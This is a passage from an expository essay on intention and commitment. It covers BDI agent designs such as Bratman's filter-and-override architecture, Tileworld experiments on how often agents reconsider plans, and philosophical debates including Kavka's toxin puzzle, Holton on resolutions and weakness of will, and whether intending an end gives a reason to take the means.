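The filter saves effort only if it takes less computation than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggest that it might check only whether actions clash in time and place, which a computer can often do quickly. They accept that such a filter will make mistakes. It may be "leaky" and let some conflicting options through, or "clogged" and block some compatible ones.

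The example of Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment, shows how the parts work together. Rosie has to fix a faulty display on a terminal. Picture tubes often burn out, so Rosie forms the intention to replace the tube and takes a new one along. On arrival, it finds that the contrast is turned off.

The opportunity analyser proposes turning up the contrast. The compatibility filter blocks this option because Rosie already intends to fix the display by replacing the tube. But turning up the contrast is much cheaper, and this triggers the filter's override. Rosie then compares the two repairs and chooses to turn up the contrast. It drops its intention to replace the tube but still intends to fix the display.

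The override didn't make this choice. It only put the option in front of deliberation, which could have kept the original plan.

### Caution, boldness and the cost of rethinking

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when a conflicting option makes it reconsider its plan, and bold when it carries on regardless. Rosie was cautious about the contrast and benefited from it. In another version of the story, Rosie finds that the old tube is repairable and, after much deliberation, decides to repair it rather than replace it. The repair is slightly better than a replacement, but Rosie would have done better overall to fit the new tube at once and go on to its next job. In a third version, the old tube is likely to break again soon, so Rosie reconsiders but keeps its original plan.

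Boldness can also help or hurt. Suppose Rosie finds a spare tube of a different kind at the site and ignores it. If the tube Rosie brought is better, ignoring the spare saved Rosie some thought. If the spare is slightly better, Rosie should have compared the two if that was easy, but was right to carry on with the worse tube if the comparison would have kept it from important work.

The authors compare the benefit of a change with the cost of deliberation in words. We can write the comparison as a rule for an agent that doesn't yet know how its deliberation would turn out. It should reopen a plan when

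p × g > c,

where p is the chance that rethinking would change the plan, g is the average gain if it does, and c is the cost of rethinking, including the work the agent could have done instead.

Suppose Rosie has a 30% chance of changing its mind about the tube and would save the equivalent of 10 minutes if it did. Rethinking takes 5 minutes, but the expected gain is only 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes, so Rosie should keep its plan. If new tubes are expensive and a change would save the equivalent of 40 minutes, the expected gain is 12 minutes and Rosie should reconsider. With the other numbers fixed, Rosie should reconsider when a change would save more than about 17 minutes.

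Even when tubes are expensive, Rosie will waste its 5 minutes of thinking on seven repairs out of ten, but over all ten it spends 50 minutes thinking and saves 120. Bratman and colleagues likewise argue that if tubes are expensive, reconsidering whenever a cheaper repair turns up may be a good strategy, even though it will sometimes waste time. Adjusting the override to avoid that waste would make Rosie miss more of the repairs worth switching to.

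No design could avoid both kinds of mistake completely. If an override let an option through only when switching to it was worthwhile, the agent would not need to deliberate, because it could adopt every option that got through.

The rule also applies to Ruth. On the earlier figures, the concert is worth half a point more to her than the trip. If rethinking has an even chance of leading her to switch, its expected gain is 0.25 points. If it also takes effort equivalent to 0.3 points, she should keep her plan. If rethinking took no effort, any chance of an improvement would justify it, so the rule supports keeping her plan only because deliberation takes effort.

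Under this rule, once the man has picked one of the two equally attractive bookstores, he shouldn't spend any effort comparing them again, because he can't expect to gain by it. But the rule doesn't explain what would be wrong with switching without stopping to think.

### When may an agent drop a goal?

In the 1988 design, the override's conditions are left for the designer to fill in. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), instead tried to state exactly when an agent may give up a goal. They built their definition of commitment out of beliefs and goals. An agent has a persistent goal that something be true if:

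1. it believes that this isn't true now;
2. it has the goal that this be true later;
3. it will keep the goal at least until it believes either that it has achieved it or that it never can.

Intending an action is then a special kind of persistent goal, in which the agent's goal is to have done the action having believed, just beforehand, that it was about to do it. Doing the action by accident therefore does not satisfy the goal.

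If Ruth had a persistent goal of visiting her friend, she couldn't drop it for the concert, or even because her friend phoned and asked her not to come, as long as the visit remained possible. Cohen and Levesque therefore added a version with an escape condition, in which the goal is relative to some further belief. If Ruth's goal of visiting is relative to her friend's wanting to see her, she may drop it if she comes to believe that her friend doesn't. The same device connects ends and means. Her goal of catching the train can be relative to her goal of visiting, so she may drop the train if she drops the visit.

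Cohen and Levesque use a household robot called Willie to show why the rules for dropping a goal need care. In one version, Willie brings its owner a beer even after the owner has said "never mind", because nothing lets it drop the goal when the owner changes their mind. In a later version, a rule allows Willie to drop a goal that has become impossible. Willie fetches the last beer in the house, smashes the bottle and leaves. A person who did this would have broken a commitment, but the rule covers only when an agent may stop pursuing a goal and does not forbid making the goal impossible.

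Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, who worked at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, treated persistence as something that could vary from one agent to another. In 1991 they defined three strategies:

- A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it.
- A single-minded agent also gives up the intention if it no longer believes that it can achieve it.
- An open-minded agent keeps the intention until it believes it has achieved it or no longer has the corresponding goal.

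Suppose snow stops all transport to the other city. A blindly committed Ruth still intends to visit, while a single-minded Ruth gives up. An open-minded Ruth also gives up if her goals can include only things she believes possible, and Rao and Georgeff build in a requirement of this kind. Now suppose the roads are clear, but Ruth has quarrelled with her friend and no longer wants to go. A single-minded Ruth still intends to visit, but an open-minded Ruth doesn't.

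The single-minded agent is also a little readier to give up than one with a persistent goal. It gives up when it no longer believes success is possible, whereas an agent with a persistent goal continues until it believes success is impossible. An agent with no opinion either way would therefore give up if it were single-minded, but not if it had a persistent goal.

In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, Rao and Georgeff show how an agent might form an intention. They represent the future as a branching tree and treat planning as repeatedly pruning it. Their example is Phil, an American politician who is certain to keep his seat in the House of Representatives but might stand for the Senate. He believes he could also retire, but he doesn't seriously consider it, so that branch is missing from the tree of his goals. He values winning a Senate seat at 300, keeping his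 House seat at 200 and losing a Senate race at 100. If he maximises expected value, he will stand for the Senate when he thinks his chance of winning is above 50%.

Suppose Phil puts his chance of winning the Senate race at 60%. Standing for the Senate is worth 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 100 = 220, so he forms the intention to stand. Later news lowers the chance to 45%, which makes standing worth only 190. An agent that chose the best option afresh at each step would return to the House race. Under all three strategies, Phil can stay in the Senate race because he still believes he could win and still wants to.

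### Commitment in Tileworld

These definitions don't specify how much commitment is good for an agent. Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated environment called Tileworld in 1990 to study this. An agent moves around a grid with obstacles, pushing tiles into holes to score points. Holes appear and disappear as it works, so a better opportunity can arise while it is carrying out a plan to fill one, or the plan can become useless.

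Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes how Pollack and Ringuette put the 1988 design into this agent. Its override compares only points, and lets a new hole through to deliberation if its score exceeds the current hole's by more than a threshold v, which the experimenter sets. Deliberation can then use a more careful estimate. This divides a hole's score by the sum of the agent's distance from the hole and twice the distance from the hole to each tile needed.

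Suppose the agent is filling a 12-point hole 4 steps away, and the two tiles it needs are 1 and 3 steps from the hole. The estimate is 12 / (4 + 2 + 6) = 1. A 20-point hole then appears 5 steps away, with its two nearest tiles each 5 steps from it. If the threshold v is 5, the 8-point difference triggers the override and the agent deliberates. The estimate for the new hole is 20 / (5 + 10 + 10) = 0.8, so the agent keeps its plan. If v were 10, the agent would keep its plan without calculating the new hole's estimate.

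However, the calculation is so short that there is little time to save. Pollack and Ringuette acknowledged that a separate filter may be redundant when deliberation is very simple. Pollack later said that the agent in the original Tileworld had too little to deliberate about for a proper study of the trade-off.

In 1991, David Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents that reconsidered their plans at different intervals. A cautious agent deliberated at every clock tick, an intermediate one after a fixed number of ticks, and a bold one only after completing its current plan. Cariani reports that the bold agents did best when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering, and that the cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. A bold agent in a fast-changing world can spend much of its time pursuing something it can no longer achieve.

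Cariani prefers to call such agents "stubborn", because "bold" might equally describe an agent that is ready to change its plans. He also objects to having agents reconsider their plans at set intervals. In his view, whether an agent should reconsider depends on what has changed, and a small new hole shouldn't distract it from a large one, however much time has passed.

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* (1994) returned to filtering by content in a richer Tileworld. The agent now had to maintain its fuel supply, and it could build stockpiles of tiles as well as fill holes. It earned more points for matching the shapes of tiles and holes. It could carry several tiles at once, but a heavier load used more fuel. The agent could now reach most goals in more than one way, and some ways were better than others.

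The experiment combined 14 degrees of commitment with 11 rates of change. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before completing its plan, while the least committed always stopped to weigh any change it noticed. Pollack ran 51 trials of each combination, 7,854 in all, each lasting 80,000 ticks. She measured effectiveness by the agent's normalised score.

More committed agents tended to do better. The difference between the most and least committed agents was modest, about 0.11 at most, and varied with how fast the world changed. Pollack tested it with the t statistic, which compares a difference in averages with the variation between trials. At the slowest rate of change, 1 on her scale, t was 1.12, too small to rule out chance. It rose to 7.00 at a rate of 20, very strong evidence of a real difference, and fell to 0.71 at the fastest rate, 60.

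She explains the pattern by two effects that grow with the world's speed. In a faster world more options turn up and there is less time to respond to them, so ignoring some of them helps more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so missing a good opportunity does more harm. Scores varied widely in the slowest world because the agent could sometimes complete every task. Both agents did badly in the fastest world. Beyond a certain point, making an agent more committed brought no further improvement.

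Commitment never became a disadvantage at the speeds Pollack tested, whereas Cariani describes the cautious agents as the best in Kinny and Georgeff's fastest worlds. The experiments may have covered different speeds. The agents' designs could also matter, since Kinny and Georgeff's bold agent did not reconsider until it had finished its plan, whatever happened, while an agent with a filter and an override can still respond to an exceptional opportunity. Pollack says she replicated and extended the earlier finding that filtering is effective, but the size of the advantage depends on the agent and the world.

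### A cheap test for reopening a plan

An agent that applied the rule p × g > c would have to estimate p and g, which could take as much thought as reconsidering the plan. Martijn Schut and colleagues tried to avoid this in Tileworld by using rough substitutes. In the first of their two models, as Cariani describes it, the agent divides its average distance from the squares on the board by its estimate of how many holes have appeared since it last deliberated. It keeps its plan if the result is larger than its distance from the hole it is heading for.

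For example, suppose the hole is 4 steps away and the average distance is 6. If one new hole has appeared, the second number is 6, so the agent carries on. If three have appeared, it is 2, so the agent deliberates. The test is quick, but it ignores how many points the new holes are worth and how close they are. Cariani doubts that these numbers are good estimates of the value of acting and of deliberating.

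He also rejects a more general version of Pollack and Ringuette's rule, which lets an option through to deliberation if it is sufficiently more desirable than the current plan. Deliberation consists mostly of working out how desirable an option is overall, so the override would take nearly as much work as the deliberation it is meant to avoid.

Cariani's own proposal is that an agent should reconsider a plan when a conflicting option has enough value in some respect the agent can assess with almost no effort. He imagines someone who has train tickets and a hotel booked for a Broadway musical and then learns that a favourite artist will be playing near home. The person knows at once who is playing, and on Cariani's view that could be enough reason to reconsider without first comparing the two evenings as a whole. The proposal would still miss options whose advantages become clear only on reflection,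 but any test that takes so little effort will miss some of these.

### Revising beliefs and plans together

Cariani separates the question of when to reopen a plan from that of how to change the rest of one's plans afterwards. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) addresses the second question. It describes versions of a household robot, Bobby, that have trouble with timing. The first drops each task when somebody gives it a new one. The second puts everything off until the last minute and reaches the shop after it has closed. The third can schedule its tasks but can't reschedule them, so when somebody asks it to clean the house at noon, it misses its shopping trip at two.

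Following the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, they divide the work between a planner, which decides what to do, and a database, which keeps the robot's beliefs and intentions consistent. An intention in the database is an action paired with a time, such as buying food at time 0, and there can be only one action for each time. The logic then distinguishes two kinds of belief:

- Strong beliefs don't depend on the robot's plans. Bobby may strongly believe that it can buy food or cleaning equipment this week but can't afford both.
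- Weak beliefs are whatever follows when the robot adds the assumption that it will carry out its intentions. If Bobby intends to buy food, it weakly believes that there will be food to cook.

The database is coherent if the robot weakly believes that it could perform all its intended actions together. Bobby can't intend to buy the food while believing that it won't have enough money, but it needn't already believe that it will. If it learns that the money is gone, it has to drop the intention to buy the food. It then also loses the belief that there will be food to cook, and so perhaps the intention to cook.

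For changes in belief, the logic builds on AGM, a theory named after its three founders, including the Alchourrón who criticised Castañeda. AGM gives conditions for accepting new information without losing more of one's old beliefs than necessary. Van Zee and colleagues extend it to intentions. In their version, new information can force the robot to give up an intention, but a new intention can't make it revise its strong beliefs. They also prove that their conditions correspond to a procedure based on ranking the possible courses of events and selecting which intentions to keep.

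Coherence alone permits some surprising plans. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 2, but doesn't have enough money for both. The two intentions may still be coherent if Bobby could rob a bank at time 1. If robbery is the only way to carry out both, Bobby's weak beliefs may even include that it will rob the bank. The authors note this consequence and treat it as a complication for their revision rules. The logic also requires less than Bratman's means-end coherence. Bobby can intend to cook tonight without having planned how to get the ingredients, as long as it doesn't believe that it can't have them.

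The database alone does not prevent a planner from changing its intentions too readily. When the planner sends a new intention, the database must accommodate it if it can do so without changing its beliefs, even if that means dropping an older intention. If Ruth's planner sent "concert on Friday" on Wednesday, her database would drop the trip and update whatever depended on it. A separate mechanism, such as the 1988 filter, has to limit how readily the planner sends intentions that conflict with earlier ones.

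### Commitment as a design choice

In each of these systems, a designer decided that the agent would keep its plans and when it would give them up. Pollack set the Tileworld agents' level of commitment for each run, so they didn't discover that commitment was useful. The programs and simulations therefore show that Bratman's kind of constraint can be built and can improve results where thinking takes time, but not that an agent without such instructions would come to treat its plans this way.

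They also do not settle whether intentions are separate states from beliefs and desires. Cariani thinks this matters little for an AI designer, who can give intentions a special role in a program either way. But different designs may produce the same behaviour. Pollack and Ringuette's override lets a new hole through the filter when its score exceeds the current hole's score by more than v. A program with no filter could reconsider on the same occasions if its designer added v points to the score of whichever hole it was already pursuing.

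Bratman suggested that designers and philosophers may need different standards for when to stick to a plan. He conjectured that a designer might judge every case of sticking to a plan by the long-run results of the habit behind it, but argued for applying this standard in a more limited way to reflective people. A designer who sets v for a robot can average over everything the robot will ever do, but if on Wednesday Ruth has already started thinking about the concert, she has to decide about this Friday.

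## When a plan should survive new evidence or temptation

Whether Ruth should keep her plan depends on what has happened since Monday.

If the rail company cancels every train on Friday, she has evidence that her plan will fail, and having made the plan gives her no reason to discount that evidence. She should find a coach or give up the trip.

Now suppose the trains are running, but Ruth's friend writes that she has to work most of the weekend. Ruth can still go, but the visit is worth less than she thought. If the loss is small, avoiding the effort of reconsidering the plan may be reason enough to carry on. But once she realizes that staying home would be better, it is hard to see why Monday's decision should still count.

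Finally, suppose nothing has changed by Friday except that it is raining, the alarm has gone off and Ruth wants to stay in bed. She knew on Monday that she hates early starts, and she will be glad by lunchtime if she goes. If a plan should ever hold against what a person wants at the time, it should hold here.

These cases are harder for the agent herself to tell apart. Lying in bed, Ruth may think that the trip was never a very good idea and that her friend would be relieved to have a quiet weekend. Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, points out that temptation can corrupt judgement in this way. A person then does what she judges best, but she wouldn't have judged it best in a calmer moment. So Ruth can easily mistake a passing desire for the discovery that her end is less worthwhile than she thought.

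### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) describes a plan that loses its point before the time comes to carry it out. A billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks for the intention, and the billionaire pays in the morning, hours before she is due to drink. She is then free to change her mind and keep the money without drinking.

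Suppose Ruth gets this offer and would pay $10,000 to avoid a day of illness (an invented figure). The outcomes are then:

| At midnight | In the afternoon | Worth to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| She intends to drink | She drinks | $990,000 |
| She intends to drink | She doesn't drink | $1,000,000 |
| She doesn't intend to drink | She drinks | −$10,000 |
| She doesn't intend to drink | She doesn't drink | $0 |

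Ruth would happily drink the toxin if that were the price of the money. But Kavka argues that she can't get the money so easily:

1. By the afternoon, Ruth either has the money or doesn't, and drinking can't change that.
2. So she will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to.
3. She knows this at midnight.
4. Nobody can intend to do something that she sees she will have no reason to do and good reason not to do.
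5. So she can't form the intention.

Ruth can't avoid this by planning to form the intention now and drop it after midnight, because that is a plan not to drink. Kavka also forbids her from hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, or a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink, which would give her a separate reason to drink.

Step 4 depends on what intentions are. Kavka thinks they are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, and he refers readers to Davidson's "Intending" for a broadly similar view. On this view, a reward for intending can't produce an intention, just as a reward for believing something can't produce the belief. If intending were instead giving oneself an order, Ruth could give the order at midnight. Kavka does allow that forming the intention may be extremely difficult rather than impossible. Many philosophers make the more cautious claim that nobody who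 understands the offer could form the intention rationally.

The argument also assumes that Ruth's intention at midnight gives her no reason to drink in the afternoon. If it could be rational to drink simply because she had planned to, she could form the intention after all. Anyone who thinks that a plan can itself give someone a reason to act therefore has to say whether Ruth's plan would give her a reason to drink the toxin.

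### Gauthier on keeping a plan that paid

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier argues that it can be rational to commit oneself to an action and then consider only options compatible with that commitment, provided one expects to do better by keeping the commitment than if one had never made it. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, quotes the central passage from Gauthier's "Assure and Threaten" (1994). On this view, in the afternoon Ruth should compare the $990,000 she gets by making and keeping the plan with the nothing she would have had without a plan, rather than compare drinking with not drinking.

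Mintoff gives a more ordinary example, in which someone offers you $30 now to mow his lawn for the ten weeks he is away. Suppose mowing is as bad for you as losing $20. Once you have the money, you would do best to leave the grass alone. But if you had expected to reason that way, you couldn't sincerely have agreed. On Gauthier's view you should mow, because you come out $10 ahead of where you would have been without the agreement. If the grass grows so fast that mowing costs you the equivalent of $40, you would end up $10 worse off than if you had never agreed, and the justification lapses. (This ignores the separate moral reason for keeping one's word.)

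Howard Sobel, one of Gauthier's critics, finds it mysterious that merely adopting an intention could make an act rational, and compares it to magic. Yet his own example seems to support Gauthier. Someone gives you a nickel now if you now intend to hand him a red pencil in five minutes, and you keep the nickel whatever you do later. Mintoff thinks a rational person could form this intention and infers that handing over the pencil must become rational. But the bother is so slight that most people would hand over the pencil without reconsidering, so the example may show only that people seldom reopen trivial plans.

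Sobel suggests that some people can make decisions they can't reverse, as if they had handcuffed themselves to the stove to avoid answering the door. Someone who could do this would get the million dollars. Mintoff replies that such a person no longer has an intention, because a handcuffed person can't reconsider and doesn't reason from the handcuffs to ways of staying where she is.

In "Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention", Bratman bases his reply to Gauthier on what Ruth can still affect. By the afternoon she has the million and can choose only whether to be ill as well, no longer between $990,000 and nothing. Gauthier can point out that people who reason as Bratman recommends never get the money. Bratman and his supporters can answer that a million dollars may be worth becoming irrational for, but that this doesn't make drinking the toxin rational. That seems the better view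 when the choice concerns a single afternoon and Ruth would disappoint nobody by not drinking.

### Anticipated regret

An argument based only on what Ruth can still affect, and how she ranks it now, would also seem to justify giving in to temptation. Bratman discusses this problem with the example of Ann, who likes to read after dinner but can't concentrate on her book if she has more than one beer with the meal. Before dinner, she prefers one beer and the book to more beer and no book. After the first beer, she briefly prefers to have a second, and afterwards she prefers the book again. *Resolution and Resolve* adds that Ann doesn't experience the new preference as compulsive, and describes cases like hers as the main concern of recent work on resolutions.

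Suppose that before and after dinner, Ann values an evening with one beer and the book at 10 and an evening with two beers and no book at 6. Just after her first beer, however, she values them at 7 and 9. If she follows her current preferences, she will order the second beer every night.

Bratman answers that a planner also cares how she will see her choice once the time for the plan is over. When Ann can foresee that she will be glad if she sticks to her plan and will regret it if she gives in, she has some reason to keep the plan even though she currently prefers the second beer. Ruth can foresee the same about getting out of bed on Friday.

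This distinguishes temptation from the toxin case. If Ruth drinks the toxin, she will be ill the next day and regret it, but she will have no regrets if she doesn't. Bratman can therefore advise Ann to keep her plan and Ruth not to drink, without claiming that a plan gives someone a reason to carry it out simply because she made it.

The test depends on how people actually look back on their choices. Suppose Ann always persuades herself afterwards that the second beer was worth it. She then has no regret to anticipate, so the test gives her no reason to hold out, although she is no better at resisting a second beer than someone who would regret it. Bratman could exclude regret or contentment that rests on self-deception, but he would then need another way to tell which of her views about the evening is right.

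### Weakness of will without akrasia

Holton puts more weight on why a person formed the intention. He calls an intention a resolution if part of its purpose is to defeat desires that the person fears she will have later. For example, someone who wants to work this evening but expects to be tempted by other things may resolve now to work. A person is weak-willed if she unreasonably gives up a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat. If she merely intended to eat at one restaurant and goes to another because of a new desire, she is fickle.

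Philosophers usually identify weakness of will with akrasia, acting against one's better judgement. Holton separates them with the example of a man who thinks every argument favours giving up meat but cheerfully admits he has never intended to stop eating it and never will. He is akratic, but he has no resolution to abandon, so Holton doesn't call him weak-willed.

The reverse happens when temptation changes a person's judgement. Suppose a woman resolves at lunchtime not to drink wine with dinner. When the bottle arrives, she decides that one glass would do her good and that a clear head matters less than she thought. She drinks it believing that this is the best thing to do, so she isn't akratic. But she has given up her resolution because of the desire it was meant to defeat.

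In *Bibliography*, an annotated list of his papers, Holton makes a similar point about Huckleberry Finn, who resolves to turn in Jim, a runaway slave, and then can't bring himself to do it. Holton thinks it plausible that Huck shows weakness of will, but far from clear that he acts against his better judgement. The example also shows that abandoning a resolution can be a good thing.

Holton first presented his account as a description of what people ordinarily mean by "weakness of will". Alfred Mele surveyed people and concluded that they use the term both for giving up resolutions and for acting against one's better judgment. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, May and Holton (2012) concede that Holton was rash to say that only giving up resolutions matches ordinary usage, but they still hold that the two failings are distinct. That distinction matters more to the question of when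 to keep a plan than which failing is called "weakness of will".

### Habits of not reconsidering

Resolutions seem to involve the kind of bootstrapping that Bratman wanted to avoid. Holton imagines a young, fit smoker who wants to give up soon. If she has resolved to stop next week, she has no reason to refuse this morning's cigarette, which would help her start the day, but if she has resolved to stop today, she should refuse it. The cigarette is the same in both cases, so her reason to refuse it seems to come from the resolution alone.

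Bales and Handfield (2021) discuss a Cookie Monster who has resolved not to eat cookies but now wants them very much. They argue that resolving to do something provides a reason to do it, so long as forming the resolution was rational. The reason isn't conclusive, since someone who has resolved to go jogging should give up the resolution if he breaks both legs.

Holton thinks a person may sometimes have a reason to keep a resolution because she may lose the ability to keep resolutions if she often breaks them. But this reason won't always outweigh the pleasure of giving in, and he relies instead on the difference between reconsidering a resolution and revising it. A smoker's resolution not to smoke gives her a strong reason not to reconsider it when she desires a cigarette. If she does reconsider, the resolution becomes one consideration among many, and she may rightly conclude that she should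 smoke.

He compares this to living under a god who punishes every correct long division. People could train themselves to get the answers wrong, which would make them irrational, or they could avoid long division, which would be inconvenient but rational. Reconsidering resolutions and always concluding that one should keep them is like getting the answers wrong, while not reconsidering them is like avoiding long division.

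The smoker can remind herself of her resolution, and even of her reasons for it, without suspending it. She doesn't have to put cigarettes out of mind, which rarely works and would make it harder to notice herself reaching for one. Holton draws support from Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have one cookie straight away or two if they waited for an adult to return. Children who could see the cookies waited much less successfully, whether they were looking at the one or the two. Some of those who waited covered their eyes or sang, and one took a nap. This fits Holton's view, although a child who isn't looking at the cookies may simply want them less.

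Holton also appeals to not reconsidering to explain cases in which someone keeps a resolution although her judgement would have changed had she reconsidered. Yao's *Strong-willed Akrasia* explores the possibility of being strong-willed in acting against one's best judgement, and Holton's account seems at first to imply that strong-willed people do this quite often. In "Rational Resolve" (2004), Holton replies that the resolute person doesn't reconsider what to do or what is best. She would judge that she should give in if she thought about it, but because she doesn't, she has no such judgement to act against. On Bratman's account, by contrast, Ann can think about the second beer as much as she likes and still refuse it, because she expects to regret drinking it.

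In the toxin case, Holton agrees with Bratman that if Ruth reconsiders once she has the money, she should decide not to drink. He finds it harder to say whether she should reconsider. The intention has served its purpose, which is a reason to reopen it, but the desire to avoid the illness is the one she resolved to resist. He doubts that a habit of leaving such intentions alone would benefit us in our world, because offers like the billionaire's almost never arise and because someone who stops to ask whether to reconsider has already begun reconsidering. But Holton thinks the habit would be rational if people could get the necessities of life only by intending to suffer pointlessly later, in which case parents would teach it to their children.

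Favours are a more realistic case. If one person has to help first, the other gains nothing more by returning the favour, so the first person won't help if he foresees this. Holton thinks both do better if each has a settled habit of returning favours without reconsidering, and if others can see that habit.

### Stubbornness, luck and moral blindness

Holton accepts that people can stick to their resolutions too firmly. If someone resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and refuses to drink when the thirst becomes terrible, they are being stubborn.

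But a habit of not reconsidering makes it hard to know when one is being stubborn. Suppose two runners have each resolved to train every morning, and each wakes with a sore knee and a strong wish to stay in bed. Both had expected to make excuses, so they go out without reconsidering. One has a slight ache and enjoys the run, while the other has a torn ligament and makes it much worse. They had the same evidence and followed the same habit, so if the first runner did well, this was partly luck. Holton can reply that he assesses the habit by its general results, and that an unusually severe pain should make a runner reconsider. That is fair, but she can tell that a pain is unusual only by paying it some attention, and doing so may be how she starts to reconsider.

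In *Reconsidering Resolutions*, Liberman (2016) doubts that resolutions can block temptation in the way Holton says. Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* treats a resolution as a pair of intentions, such as an intention not to smoke and a further intention not to let desire for a cigarette change one's mind. Liberman objects that temptation can undermine the second as easily as the first. A smoker who persuades herself that one cigarette is harmless can also persuade herself that it is harmless to think the matter over. Holton's appeal to habit helps, because a habit doesn't depend on the smoker deciding each time to follow it. But then much of her resistance comes from training rather than from the resolution.

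A more troubling objection is that people who hold steadily to their plans may fail to notice moral reasons. Suppose that on her way to the station Ruth passes an elderly neighbour sitting on a wall and looking unwell. She has already ruled out anything that would make her miss the train, so she doesn't consider stopping. She has no ill will towards him, and if she had thought about it she would have judged that she ought to help. Paul argues in *Good intentions and the road to hell* (2017) that we should expect such failures on any theory that explains self-governance partly by limits on deliberation. Intentions filter out incompatible options and resolutions block further reflection, and sometimes the option they exclude is the right one. Paul concludes that on such theories people can be to blame for what they fail to notice, even if the failure reflects no indifference or bad values.

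A planner could try to make exceptions for emergencies, as the 1988 architecture does with its override. This would help if Ruth noticed that the neighbour was ill, but less so if she was so intent on her train that she only saw someone sitting on a wall.

### A norm of persistence

Bratman later defended consistency and coherence on the grounds that they help people govern their own lives. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) extends this defence to keeping a plan over time and arrives at what he calls a "modest plan conservatism".

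What this norm adds is clearest when a person's reasons don't settle what she should do. In an example of Jean-Paul Sartre's, a student in occupied France has to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French. The considerations on each side are so different that he can't rank them, and either choice would be reasonable. If he decides to stay, sets off for England a month later and then turns back, each decision might be reasonable by itself, but he is hardly running his own life. Bratman thinks the student's earlier decision can give him a rational ground for staying, whereas Sartre wrote of the "total inefficacy" of past resolutions.

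The norm allows an agent to change her plans as she learns. Bratman notes that someone who sensibly revises the details of a plan can still be governing herself, because the larger plan continues. So Ruth can take a coach instead of the train. She may also give up the trip if she realizes that the concert is clearly better. But if she would be equally happy to visit either of two friends and has picked one, the norm counts against switching to the other on a whim.

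If Ruth cares about governing her life over time, she also has a reason to resist temptation and get up on Friday morning that doesn't depend on what she expects to regret. Bratman argues that people who can already plan and govern themselves over time are under rational pressure to make such self-government one of their ends. He doesn't think its value alone requires Ruth to care about it, since life is too short to pursue everything valuable.

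Millgram doubts that most people have this end, or rank it very highly if they do. Romance novels and thrillers suggest that many people long to be swept away by passion or events, and people willingly have children or take jobs that leave them much less control over their lives. In another of his examples, a battalion commander acting on orders isn't governing himself, but his superiors rightly expect him to plan consistently and carry out his plans. If he fails, he seems to make the same mistake as someone who fails while running her own life, and Millgram thinks the explanation should be the same for both.

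## Whether intending an end gives a reason to take the means

Many philosophers deny that intending an end gives a person an additional reason to take the means, because she could then give herself a reason to do something pointless simply by deciding to do it. But if someone asks Ruth why she is buying a train ticket, she may answer that she intends to visit a friend on Friday. This makes her intention sound like a reason to buy the ticket, in addition to whatever makes the visit worthwhile. Holton's smoker also seemed to get a reason from her resolution.

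### Rotating the bathroom tiles

White imagines deciding, for no good reason, to turn the square tiles in his bathroom by 90 degrees. He would have to tear up the tiles, rotate them and stick them down again, and the floor would then look and work exactly as it did before. If his decision gave him a reason for each step, it would give him a reason for the whole job, because the job consists only of these steps. Deciding on a worthless project would therefore make it at least slightly worth doing. This is the bootstrapping objection, which Bratman first raised in his 1981 paper.

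Someone might reply that the decision does give him a reason, but one so weak that we overlook it next to the dust and expense. White therefore adds an argument that doesn't depend on how we react to the tiles:

1. A person choosing an end should compare the reasons for and against it with the reasons for and against the alternatives.
2. These include the reasons for and against what she would have to do to achieve it.
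3. If intending the end gave her extra reasons to take the means, the case for the end would become stronger once she intended it.
4. She would then need to know which end she was going to choose before she could tell which one she had good enough reason to choose.

But she makes the comparison in order to choose, so her choice can't be one of the things she compares.

The obvious alternative is that reasons for the means come from what makes the end worth achieving, regardless of what the person intends. A parent should enrol her child in school because she ought to see that the child gets an education, even if she doesn't intend to. Carla, who is determined to ruin Ralph's reputation, has no reason to spread rumours about him.

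Bratman has two complaints about treating intentions as reasons. One is that it makes intentions too weak. Suppose Ruth can reach her friend only if she books a ticket by Wednesday night, and she finds the booking site maddening. If her intention to travel were just one reason to book, her irritation might outweigh it. She could then reasonably leave the ticket unbooked and still intend to travel. But it is a mistake to do both, however bad the site is.

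Bratman's other objection is that treating intentions as reasons makes them too strong, since a bad decision would help to justify itself. If the man with the tiles had a free Saturday and barely minded whether he worked on the floor or rested on the sofa, even a slight reason created by his decision could be enough to favor working on the floor. In Bratman's own theory, Ruth doesn't weigh her intentions alongside her other reasons.

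### Giving up the end instead

Broome (2002), in *Practical reasoning*, also denies that an intention gives a reason to take the means. He thinks that a person who intends an end and believes some means necessary is under a strict requirement. Other considerations can't outweigh it, but she can meet it by giving up the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) distinguishes this "wide" requirement, which covers the whole combination of attitudes, from a "narrow" one, which tells her to intend the means:

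| | Narrow version | Wide version |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement | If you intend an end and believe you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, you must intend the means. | You must not intend an end, believe you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, and fail to intend the means. |
| A man who intends to rotate his tiles for no reason | He must intend to tear them up. | He must intend to tear them up, leave them as they are, or stop believing that he needs to tear them up. |
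| A ruler who can stay in power only by killing a rival | He must intend to kill the rival. | He must intend to kill the rival, give up staying in power, or stop believing that he needs to kill anyone. |

Neither man should abandon a well-supported belief just to escape the difficulty, so in practice each has to choose between taking the means and giving up the end. The narrow version leaves the ruler no such choice, and if he also ought to do whatever it requires, he ought to intend a murder. Under the wide version, he can meet the requirement by resigning. The wide version isn't too weak either, because under it Ruth is still at fault if she keeps intending to travel but doesn't book.

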